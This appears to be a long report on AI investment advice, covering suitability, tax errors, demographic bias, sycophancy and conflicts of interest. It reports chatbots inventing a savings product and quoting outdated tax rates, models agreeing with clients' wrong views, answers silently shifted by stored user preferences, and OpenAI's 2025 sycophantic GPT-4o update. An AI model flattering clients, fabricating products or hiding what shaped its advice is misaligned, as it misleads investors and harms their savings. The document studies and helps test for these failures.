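The last row shows that even the cautious portfolio would fall below the client's floor if shares lost more than half their value, as American shares did between October 2007 and March 2009. The client can afford to lose $40,000, so the most they can hold in shares is $40,000 divided by the worst fall the adviser wants to plan for. That gives about $114,000 for a 35% fall and about $73,000 for a 55% fall. Competent advisers will disagree about which fall to use, and either choice could have a reasonable basis, but the portfolio with $216,000 in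 shares exceeds both limits.

Caution can also be unsuitable. The client could leave everything in cash and never fall below the floor in dollars. But if prices rise by 3% a year, $180,000 will buy in 20 years what just under $100,000 buys today, and a 61-year-old may well live that long.

### Wrong tax rules and invented products

In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account. The allowance is only £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the deliberate mistake. Laughlin writes in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT's answer could have led the user to breach the tax authority's rules. The exercise also covered other subjects, such as travel and health. Across all subjects, TechRound gives scores of 70% for Google's AI search summaries, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI.

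Which? ran a new test in 2026, this time only on money questions. Its journalists put 15 common questions to the free versions of five tools and marked each answer for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. For accuracy, Which? gave Gemini 67%, Copilot 66%, Google's summaries 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. These are average marks, so 67% doesn't mean a third of the answers were wrong. The tools did best on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how much the state pension pays.

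Some of the errors were serious. Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to a service that has closed. Copilot and Google's summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The rate for higher earners selling shares rose from 20% to 24% that month, so someone with a taxable gain of £10,000 who relied on the old rate would set aside £2,000 but owe £2,400. When Which? didn't say that the user lived in Britain, the answers often applied to the US. Several replies to a request for investment tips left out the risks of investing.

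Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample, and OpenAI reported that its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results. Google is right that 15 questions are too few to rank five chatbots whose scores are within nine points of one another. But they are enough to show that a chatbot can invent a savings product, and a firm would have no reasonable basis for recommending a product that doesn't exist.

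Free chatbots aren't the best systems available. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a service that lets paying American users connect their financial accounts. It launched with GPT-5.5 Thinking, which scored 79 out of 100 on complex personal finance tasks that OpenAI had developed with more than 50 finance professionals, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. For suitability, the most important question is whether the models lost points for slightly thin explanations or for bad mistakes about tax, and the scores from OpenAI's own test don't show which.

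Tax also stands out in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), which breaks personal finance down by topic. Depending on the model, commercial models answered 40% to 100% of income tax planning questions correctly, while open models, which anyone can download and run, answered 10% to 30% correctly. On retirement planning, commercial models scored 65% to 100% and open models 30% to 55%. Each topic seems to have had only about 20 questions, so one answer changes a score by roughly five points, but the gap between commercial and open models is larger than that. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers to keep client data private may lose a good deal of accuracy.

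Errors also affect recommendations of particular shares. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested the stock market predictions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. It found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information in the models' recommendations, but also found that the models could beat the market under proper guidance and supervision. The errors are more relevant here, because a stock pick that beats the market may still be wrong for a client who needs the money in two years.

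### How well model-built portfolios fit

An early study, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), found that GPT-4 suggested suitable portfolios that reflected an investor's risk tolerance, risk capacity and interest in sustainability. On historical data, the portfolios would have performed about as well as a professionally managed benchmark after adjusting for risk. But they favoured investments in the investor's home country and changed little with the investment horizon. The horizon is the reason a portfolio of mostly shares would not suit the 61-year-old.

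Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) were much more critical in *Biased echoes*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varied the investor's age and appetite for risk, and collected 270 portfolios. Over 93% of the share holdings were in American companies, compared with 59% for a fund that tracks the whole world market. Up to 28% of the money went into three of the most heavily traded investments of the previous three months, compared with 9% for the world fund. More than half went into actively managed funds or individual holdings, and the portfolios had higher costs than the world fund. The researchers later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose portfolios were even more concentrated in the dominant sectors and cost more.

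Part of this comes from the study's design. The prompt asked for the name and ticker symbol of each investment, which encourages a list of individual shares. Winder and colleagues also counted money market investments and individual bonds as "active", so a sensible holding for a nervous client would raise a portfolio's risk score. Many human advisers in the United States would also put most of a client's share holdings in American companies. The trend-chasing result is harder to explain in these ways.

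Newer models seem to pick fewer individual shares. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives. Nearly all would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. The proportion of their portfolios in shares would fall after 45, in line with standard theory. The results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The advice was weaker when a person's circumstances changed. People who followed it would cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even if they had enough savings, would spend too little in retirement, and would let their portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them.

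The typical advice looks decent, but suitability depends on the individual client, and there the evidence is less favourable. *One Size Fits None* states the problem most strongly. Ross and Lo argue that advice that follows a single fact about the client can't be suitable whatever the correct portfolio is, so the flaw can be seen without knowing that portfolio. They measured this with a concentration score, which squares each fact's fraction of the predictive weight and adds the results. The score is 0.1 if ten facts matter equally and 1 if only one matters. For the shares that GPT-4o recommended, it was 0.78, almost all of it due to stated risk tolerance. Even for GPT-5.4, risk tolerance carried 55% of the weight.

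A recommendation that depends mostly on one fact about the client can still be suitable. By the same measure, one of the most concentrated decisions was how much to put in tax-advantaged accounts, which depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal. An adviser should use that fact, because the list of products included a college savings plan. Retirement funds that adjust their holdings by the investor's expected retirement date take account of little besides age, and they suit many people. Regulators also judge the recommendation a client receives rather than how many facts went into it. But a rule of thumb that works for most clients fails those whose other circumstances matter, such as the 61-year-old, and they will get the same confident explanation as everybody else.

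More than one family of models ignores stated facts. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's own language. The advice was nearly uniform, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. The models also ignored the household's balance sheet when the prompt stated it. An explanation that mentions the client's mortgage is therefore poor evidence that the mortgage affected the recommendation.

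Human advisers aren't a perfect standard either. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which 190 professional advisers and nine models each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The human advisers showed signs of projecting their own preferences onto clients. Most of the AI configurations chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. However, some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one GPT-5.2 configuration closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' choices.

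Over 20 years, the most cautious configuration would turn £100,000 into an estimated £189,100, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human result to £190,300, removing almost all of the advantage, which is why best interest includes cost. The similar totals don't show that the two kinds of advice are equally suitable, since a client who could easily bear more risk may get a poor portfolio from the model and an expensive one from the adviser. The co-authors warn against mistaking caution for suitability and against judging a model by its average recommendation, because a model can match the human average while giving the wrong portfolio to each client.

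### One profile, several answers

When Bakshi and colleagues repeated identical prompts, the portfolios that current models recommended varied fairly little, even though language models choose their words partly by chance. Setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference to how far the advice moved when the client's answer about risk changed.

The bigger inconsistency comes from the client's own answer about risk. The researchers described 100 households to seven current models eleven times each, changing only a risk rating from 0 to 10. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the recommended share in stocks rose by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Among real households in otherwise similar circumstances, the share held in stocks differs by only about 9 points across that range. Real households may hold too little or too much in stocks, so their holdings aren't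 a measure of correct advice.

At a risk-tolerance rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. That may be the only legally safe answer, since a British firm can't recommend more risk than the client will tolerate. A good adviser would still tell a 30-year-old how much growth they might miss by holding no stocks for decades.

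At a rating of 10, the top of the scale, the models did limit older clients' exposure to stocks. They recommended about 85% in stocks for people under 40 and 55% for people aged 60 or over. If the 61-year-old answered 10 and received that average recommendation, they would hold $132,000 in shares, lose $46,200 in a 35% fall, and have $133,800 left after spending the $60,000. That is far more than the 90% portfolio would leave, but still $6,200 below the floor. The households in the experiment had no planned withdrawal in their profiles, so the models did nothing wrong there. But even a sensible adjustment for age can't replace knowing about the $60,000 withdrawal.

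A client who consults the assistant often could trade back and forth as their mood changes. In the audit, recommendations shifted by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points after a changed answer. On a $180,000 portfolio, each shift would mean selling between $43,000 and $63,000 of one investment to buy another. Four shifts a year would replace the portfolio about 1.2 times, well below the turnover rate of six that suggests excessive trading. The trades probably wouldn't break the rule on excessive trading, but they could cost the client taxes and trading expenses for no benefit, and the firm would have trouble explaining why all four recommendations were in the client's best interest.

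The choice of model also matters. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* reports the default risk attitudes of three model families given no information about the client. Gemini was moderately willing to take risks and very consistent, Llama was more cautious, and GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. A firm that switches to another supplier's model may unintentionally change its clients' portfolios.

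### The client's sex and background

An investor profile doesn't include sex, caste or race. If anything, women's longer average lives would justify a longer horizon and somewhat more in shares, but models have tended to recommend less in shares for women than for men.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collects 31,734 replies from GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date. Each invented Indian client made the same request, and only details such as sex, caste, education and district changed. The model itself estimated each client's finances before and after the advice. It estimated men's total resources to be 60% higher than those of comparable women before the advice, and 47% higher afterwards. It also gave lower estimates for clients from disadvantaged castes. It more often steered women towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial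 literacy, and men towards investing and starting businesses.

Mahajan notes that the estimates partly reflect real inequality. When the prompt named the client's district, the gap between men and women after the advice shrank to 8%. The estimates may be close to right for average Indians, but if a client hasn't said how much she has saved, the model should ask her rather than predict it, because a guess based on her sex will bring the inequality into her advice.

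The effect is smaller in newer American tests but persists. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that people who wrote to GPT-5.2 the way men do would have around 5% more wealth at age 60 than people who wrote the way women do, mainly because the model recommended more stocks to the first group. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since women who say they dislike risk should get safer portfolios. But gender labels alone accounted for a third of the gap in recommended stocks, and that part is much harder to justify. Using race labels instead left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

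Age is the clearest source of unequal treatment in the newest models. In the Bakshi audit, replacing each household's first risk answer with its second moved the recommendation by an average of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Part of the difference was due to younger people changing their answers more often. But each level of change also moved the advice further for the younger group, by about 32 points compared with about 25. Poorer households also got less stable advice, but mostly because they were younger. Recommending more stocks to young people is easy to defend, but this greater sensitivity to a changed answer is harder to justify.

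### What search, calculators and instructions can fix

Web search helps less than one would hope with errors such as outdated tax rates, even though it lets a model look up the current ones. Perplexity and Google's summaries are built around web search, and they had two of the three lowest accuracy marks in the Which? test. A model that searches relies on whatever pages it finds, which in that test included Reddit threads, an Instagram reel and a YouTube video promoting shares. A firm can restrict its assistant to the tax authority's website and the firm's own product list, which should prevent most of the invented accounts and outdated allowances.

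Models also have to use the search tool. Ross and Lo's model never used it when it was merely available, and used it for only 0.7% of clients when encouraged, so they made searching compulsory. GPT-5.4's portfolios then became slightly more diversified and also more alike. The similarity score, which divides the overlap between two portfolios by their combined extent, rose from 0.36 to 0.43, meaning that two clients had roughly 53% of their money in the same products before and 60% after. The portfolios probably became more alike because the researchers had told the models to look up interest rates, market performance and the economy, which are the same for everyone. Search can correct a model's errors about the world, but it would not have revealed the $60,000.

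Calculators have a similar limit. Any spreadsheet can calculate that $216,000 of shares becomes $140,400 after a 35% fall. But a correct calculation can still answer the wrong question, as in the Indian tax case. The newest models in that test did look up the client's residency first. A calculator would also prevent accidental breaches of the floor, provided somebody had entered it.

Instructions in the prompt change recommendations little, so a firm can't meet the fiduciary standard by quoting it to the model. Winder and colleagues added "I don't want to pay any management fees" to requests to ChatGPT. Costs fell only slightly, and 48% of the money still went into actively managed funds or individual holdings. That was an old model, but Bakshi and colleagues told seven current models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest, and the recommendations followed the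 risk answer about as closely as they did without that instruction.

In *ShiJianBench*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared investment advice from language models with advice from fixed rules. They simulated 27 types of Chinese fund investor, who differed in risk profile, financial knowledge and wealth, and tuned the simulation to the behaviour of 7,199 real users. The simulation replayed the actual market from February 2021 to January 2026, and the investors consulted a different adviser in each run. One adviser applied preset suitability and risk rules to the same client information that the models received.

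| Adviser | Investor outcomes | Quality of the messages | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Personalised fixed rules | 64.9 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Neutral information, no recommendations | 61.0 | 15.4 | 54.0 |

(The overall score also includes a measure of value to the business, which hardly differed between these advisers.)

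The models wrote much better messages than the fixed rules did, but their investors did no better. Clients of two models built for finance, Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT, scored 58.7 and 58.9 for investor outcomes, worse than clients who received no recommendations. These investors were simulated, and real people might follow a well-written message more faithfully than a dull one. Every adviser passed a compliance check that covered unsuitable encouragement to trade, invented facts and recommendations that conflicted with the investor's constraints. That is mildly reassuring, but GPT-4o did the checking. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts, though a pass-or-fail check doesn't show how often each adviser came close to failing.

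## When the model tells clients what they want to hear

Suppose the assistant tells the 61-year-old that a portfolio with 90% in shares doesn't fit their plans, and the client replies, "I've followed the market for thirty years, and it's about to take off." The client still needs the $60,000 and the $140,000, so the recommendation shouldn't change. If the assistant now recommends the 90% portfolio, it is putting agreement with the client ahead of the client's interests.

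Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), defines a reply as sycophantic if it endorses what users believe, want or think of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or hold firm. Meta's definition is more useful to a compliance officer, who can read a reply but can't observe what a model is pursuing. It also doesn't treat agreeing with a client who is right as sycophancy.

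### Error, respect and selling

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy to include only mistakes that a model would not have made without information about the user. A model that gives the correct tax rate until a client insists on an outdated one is sycophantic, but giving everyone the outdated rate is an ordinary mistake.

Respecting a client's choice is different from telling them what they want to hear. Clients may take risks that their adviser thinks unwise, but the adviser should explain the problem before leaving the decision to them. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) argues that an investing assistant should work within the investor's risk tolerance and approach, but should object when market evidence contradicts the investor's reasoning or when investors break their own rules. Most personalised software aims only to match the user's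 preferences, but an investing assistant does harm if it always confirms what the investor already believes.

A sycophantic model shifts its advice towards whatever the client already favours, even if the firm earns nothing from it, whereas a salesperson steers the client towards whatever pays the firm. Both can lead to the same recommendation, for instance when a client is keen on an expensive fund that the firm sells.

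Sycophancy is therefore mainly a failure of care, and it can happen without a conflict of interest. An American investment adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, and a British firm may recommend only what is suitable. Neither standard makes an exception for plans the client suggested, so the adviser has to tell a client whose favourite plan is unsuitable. A broker has slightly more freedom, because carrying out an order that the customer thought of alone isn't a recommendation. But if the broker's AI assistant calls the order "a great move at your age", that comment may be a recommendation.

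### How training can produce it

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings may come from people, from a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or from a language model that follows written grading criteria.

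One common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* gets the reward *r*ᵢ, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer's "advantage" is approximately (*r*ᵢ − μ)/σ. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into one AI company. Two answers praise the plan and get 8 and 7 out of 10, while two warn against it and get 5 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.58, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training then makes the praise more likely and the warnings less likely, even though nobody decided that concentrated bets are good. If the same thing happens with essays, business plans and arguments with relatives, the model may learn that agreement generally earns a higher reward.

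This account assumes that raters prefer agreement, but the evidence for that is weaker than people often suppose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human ratings that developers use for training. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

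Ratings that reward agreement with correct users may still teach a model to agree with users generally. The choice of raters also matters. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Written grading criteria can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic. The Meta researchers asked a language model to write criteria for desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy, and its criteria for "supportiveness" penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with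 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The difference is small, and the researchers chose values likely to produce it, but it appeared for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. A wealth manager that trains its assistant to be supportive should check whether its criteria also reward inappropriate agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous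 version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of the user also made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment that didn't separate the effect of each change.

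OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

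The episode should worry any firm that judges its assistant by client ratings, because user approval probably helped cause the fault and was one reason the update was released. If a firm's assistant had picked up such an update automatically, the assistant its clients used on Friday would also have behaved differently from the one the firm tested on Wednesday.

### How models score on general tests

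Meta's test has 3,298 messages from invented users, each making a claim whose validity the researchers had labelled in advance. Another language model grades the replies. It matched the majority verdict of three human graders on 92% of a sample. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A developer can evidently make sycophancy rare, at least in a test of this kind. (The newest models in it were from the generation of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have all released newer ones since.)

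The models agreed most readily with the users who were least willing to hear criticism. Inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and 14.0% when the user invited disagreement. A client who has already decided to put their retirement savings into one share is likely to sound defensive or treat the decision as settled.

The models were also more sycophantic when they had more information about the user. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the sycophancy rate by 7 points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the user's profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no personal information.

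This is awkward for financial advice because the law requires the adviser to know the client, and the obvious way to use an investor profile is to give it to the model. A list of ages, balances and dates may have less effect than Meta's profiles, which described invented people with unusually obvious preferences. The test also covers only claims that a grader can check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that their method doesn't measure sycophancy on questions with no single right answer, which include many investment questions.

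### Tests on financial questions

The evidence from finance is thin. No published experiment seems to have measured how often a model changes its recommended portfolio when a client objects without offering new facts. There also seem to be no good figures on how often current models endorse a client's concentrated bet. The closest test is by Zhao and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. They asked eight models questions about company filings, then tried to change their answers in several ways. In one version, the user rejected the answer, whether or not it was correct, and asked for another attempt. In another, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In other tests, the researchers gave the models invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer.

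| Model | Correct without pressure | After "that's wrong, try again" | After the user proposes a wrong answer | With contrary user preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

(These results are from FinanceBench, one of two sets of questions in the study.)

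GPT-5.2 withstood open disagreement and even corrected a few mistakes when asked to try again. Zhao and colleagues call the effect of open disagreement low to modest, but it was larger than that for some models. All four models did much worse when they had a description of the user's preferences. Neutral text of the same kind left accuracy at 80% or above, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. On the other set of questions, which required the models to find the filings themselves, a user's wrong suggestion cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 62% to 36%.

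The models often didn't mention that the user's preferences had affected their answers. On that harder set, when the preferences came from a memory tool rather than the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 65% to 54% and never acknowledged the effect, so a client reading such an answer would have no reason to doubt it.

When a second model filtered the preferences out of the input, GPT-5.2 recovered from 49% to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro from 24% to 61%. Filtering is harder in investment advice because some preferences belong in the recommendation. The filter would have to remove "tech shares can't lose" but keep "I can't bear to lose more than a tenth of my savings". The study's percentages also don't carry over to portfolios, because the study was adversarial by design and dealt with figures in company accounts, which are either right or wrong.

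In a study of portfolio advice, Bakshi and colleagues changed the client's answer about risk, which an adviser should take into account, rather than an opinion about the market. The recommended share in stocks moved by at least 20 points for between 23% and 35% of households, depending on the model. If these swings came from a tendency to please the speaker, they should be larger when the request is in the client's own voice. In a check on 100 households, that wording left Claude Sonnet 5.5's average swing at 11.8 points and raised Mistral Large 4's from 18.2 to 20.5, a change within the margin of error. The models may therefore be relying too much on one item in the profile.

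Ross and Lo note that investors overstate their risk tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses. A model that closely follows a client's latest answer will therefore tend to recommend more shares after prices have risen and fewer after they have fallen, as it would if it matched its advice to the client's mood.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that portfolios under GPT-5.2's advice drifted with the market almost one for one. If a rally lifted shares from 60% to 70% of a portfolio, the model would leave them at about 70%, whereas a typical household in earlier research would end up nearer 65%. The pattern persisted when the researchers gave the model the existing allocation directly. This is inertia rather than sycophancy, because the client hadn't expressed an opinion, but it gives little reason to expect that a model will challenge a portfolio that has drifted into too much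 risk.

### A paired test

A firm can measure sycophancy in its own assistant by writing a set of client profiles and sending each one twice, in separate conversations, with the same facts but opposite opinions. The 61-year-old might add "I'm sure AI shares will keep climbing" in one conversation and "I'm sure AI shares are about to crash" in the other. Each profile should state the client's risk tolerance, so that the model has no good reason to infer it from the opinion. The firm must also decide beforehand what counts as a different recommendation, such as a change of more than ten percentage points in the proportion held in shares.

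If the recommendation changes in 30 of 200 pairs, the rate is 15%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the model's answers vary by chance. The firm can estimate how many by checking their direction. Suppose the optimistic client got more in shares in 27 of the 30 pairs and less in the other 3. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers, and would produce a split this lopsided less than once in 100,000 tries. Subtracting the 3 from the 27 gives an estimate that the opinion changed the advice in 24 pairs, or 12% of all pairs tested. The firm should then read the recommendations, because a move from 40% to 52% in shares may leave both portfolios suitable, but spending the $60,000 reserve on AI shares would not.

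A version with pushback would start with one recommendation and have the client object to it. This is closer to a real conversation, and a model that isn't swayed by an opinion in the opening message might still change its recommendation after the third objection.

An assistant could pass all these tests by never changing its recommendations, which would also be a fault. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies confirmation bias in models, meaning a tendency to keep their investment views despite contrary evidence. The firm therefore needs some pairs in which the client adds a fact that should change the recommendation, such as losing a job.

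### Whether human advisers correct their clients

Human advisers, the natural comparison, have a poor record on this. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for advisers to encourage, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others ran against the advisers' interests, including one with a lot of shares in the client's employer, a risky concentration, and one made up of very cheap index funds, a sensible way to invest.

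The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

The advisers were willing to contradict a client, but the client they contradicted was already investing well. That looks more like selling than sycophancy, because a purely sycophantic adviser would have praised the index funds as warmly as the returns-chasing. A firm could use the auditors' design to distinguish the two in a language model by giving its assistant the same portfolios and recording which ones it challenged.

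The study predates Regulation Best Interest, so advisers may behave differently now. Even so, it suggests that a client who leaves a flattering chatbot for a human adviser may not hear the truth there either. The paired test needs no actors, so a firm can test a model far more cheaply than a human adviser and repeat the test after every update.

### Whether clients notice bad advice

Sycophancy would matter less if clients recognised bad advice and ignored it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment on this. The behavioural research firm ran it with the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's regulator. Across two waves, 7,771 adults in Canada divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. A short questionnaire classed each as a growth, balanced or conservative investor. Most then received a suggestion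 from a human adviser called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. The suggestion was either sound or plainly wrong for their type. The table shows the average proportion people put in shares, using sound suggestions from the first wave and unsound ones from the second.

| Investor type | No suggestion | Sound suggestion | Unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 63% (advised 80%) | 50% (advised 15%) |
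| Balanced | 41% | 47% (advised 60%) | 35% (advised 20%) |
| Conservative | 35% | 28% (advised 20%) | 45% (advised 75%) |

Conservative investors who got the unsound suggestion put 10 percentage points more in shares than those who got no suggestion, moving about a quarter of the way towards a portfolio that was clearly too risky for them. Overall, people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones, by the researchers' measure. That doesn't prove they could tell good advice from bad, because growth investors who got no advice were already closer to the sound proportion of shares (23 points away) than to the unsound one (42 points away).

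People also reported trusting the unsound advice about as much as the sound advice. The largest difference in trust between any two groups was 2.8%, between those who got unsound advice from the AI tool and those who got sound advice from the human.

The source of the advice made no clear difference either. Participants followed the human with an AI tool most closely, but the difference didn't meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* infers from the similar results for Alex and Kai that Canadians trust AI suggestions. That seems fair, although the money was hypothetical and nobody had a conversation with Kai. About a tenth of the participants had already used an AI application for financial information or advice, and over 90% of those said it had informed their decisions at least moderately.

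Newer research suggests that people trust advice more simply because it agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. Participants in the Takayanagi experiment also felt more trust in the adviser whose persona was associated with worse decisions.

The Ontario researchers found something similar by accident. In their first wave, the unsound suggestions put 20% in cash, which the researchers considered far too much, and the sound ones put 5%. Participants stayed 14.5% closer to the unsound suggestions. This puzzled the researchers until they added a group that received no advice, which also held about 20% in cash. People had followed the bad advice more closely because it matched what they already wanted. A firm therefore can't expect complaints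 to reveal a sycophantic assistant, at least until the market falls.

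## Loyalty and conflicts of interest in an AI adviser

If an assistant steers the 61-year-old towards whatever pays the firm, the problem is mainly disloyalty rather than sycophancy. An American investment adviser may not place its own interest ahead of the client's, and must get the client's informed consent to any conflict of interest it doesn't eliminate.

### What counts as disclosure and consent

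The SEC's 2019 interpretation requires disclosure specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and accept or reject it. An adviser can't just say that it has "conflicts", or that it "may" have one when it already does. The Robare Group, an investment adviser, told clients that it might receive a certain kind of compensation when it already had an arrangement to receive it, and the SEC found this disclosure inadequate. A firm that has instructed its assistant to favour its own funds therefore can't just warn clients that the assistant "may" recommend them.

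The SEC is less strict about consent. A client can consent without signing anything, by staying with the adviser after receiving the disclosure. The adviser doesn't have to check that each client understood, but it can't assume consent if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the client didn't understand. A chat assistant makes that knowledge harder to deny, because the firm's logs will include messages that show a misunderstanding, such as "and you don't earn anything from this, do you?"

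Regulation Best Interest relies less on disclosure because it also requires brokers to mitigate some conflicts and eliminate others. A broker that limits what it recommends, for instance to its own funds, must disclose the limit and prevent it from leading to recommendations that put the broker's interest first.

The mitigation requirement fits AI badly because it covers incentives for a "natural person" who works for the broker. A broker that pays staff extra for selling a house fund has to mitigate that incentive. If it writes the same preference into its assistant's instructions, it could argue that it only has to disclose the conflict. That argument shouldn't succeed, since the care obligation still forbids recommendations that put the broker's interest ahead of the customer's.

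British and EU investment firms must try to prevent or manage conflicts of interest, and may rely on disclosure only as a last resort. Since the end of 2012, the UK has also banned most commission from product providers to firms that advise ordinary investors, but the ban doesn't stop a bank from preferring its own funds.

### Where a conflict can sit

| Place in the system | Example | Firm's interest or only a bias? |
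|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Hidden text tells the model to prefer the firm's own funds | Firm's interest |
| Product list | The assistant can recommend only funds whose managers pay the firm | Firm's interest |
| Referral fees | The firm earns $100 when a client opens an account through a link | Firm's interest |
| Advertising | A brokerage pays to appear beside the answer | Interest of the company selling the ad |
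| Training rewards | Training favours replies that lead to longer chats or more trades | Firm's interest, if chats or trades bring in money |
| Learned brand preferences | The model names a famous fund company because its training text often did | Only a bias, unless the firm profits from it |

Some of these conflicts of interest predate language models. *Agentic AI* (2026) points to robo-advisers' affiliated funds and cash programmes, of which Schwab's was the costliest example. A firm that adds a conversational assistant to such a business has the same conflicts, even if the assistant's instructions never mention them.

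Conflicts of interest are harder to spot in an assistant's training rewards than in its instructions. Brokers usually earn more when customers trade. If a broker trains its assistant on whether the customer placed an order afterwards, the assistant will learn to write messages that produce orders. A compliance officer who reads only the assistant's instructions would miss this conflict.

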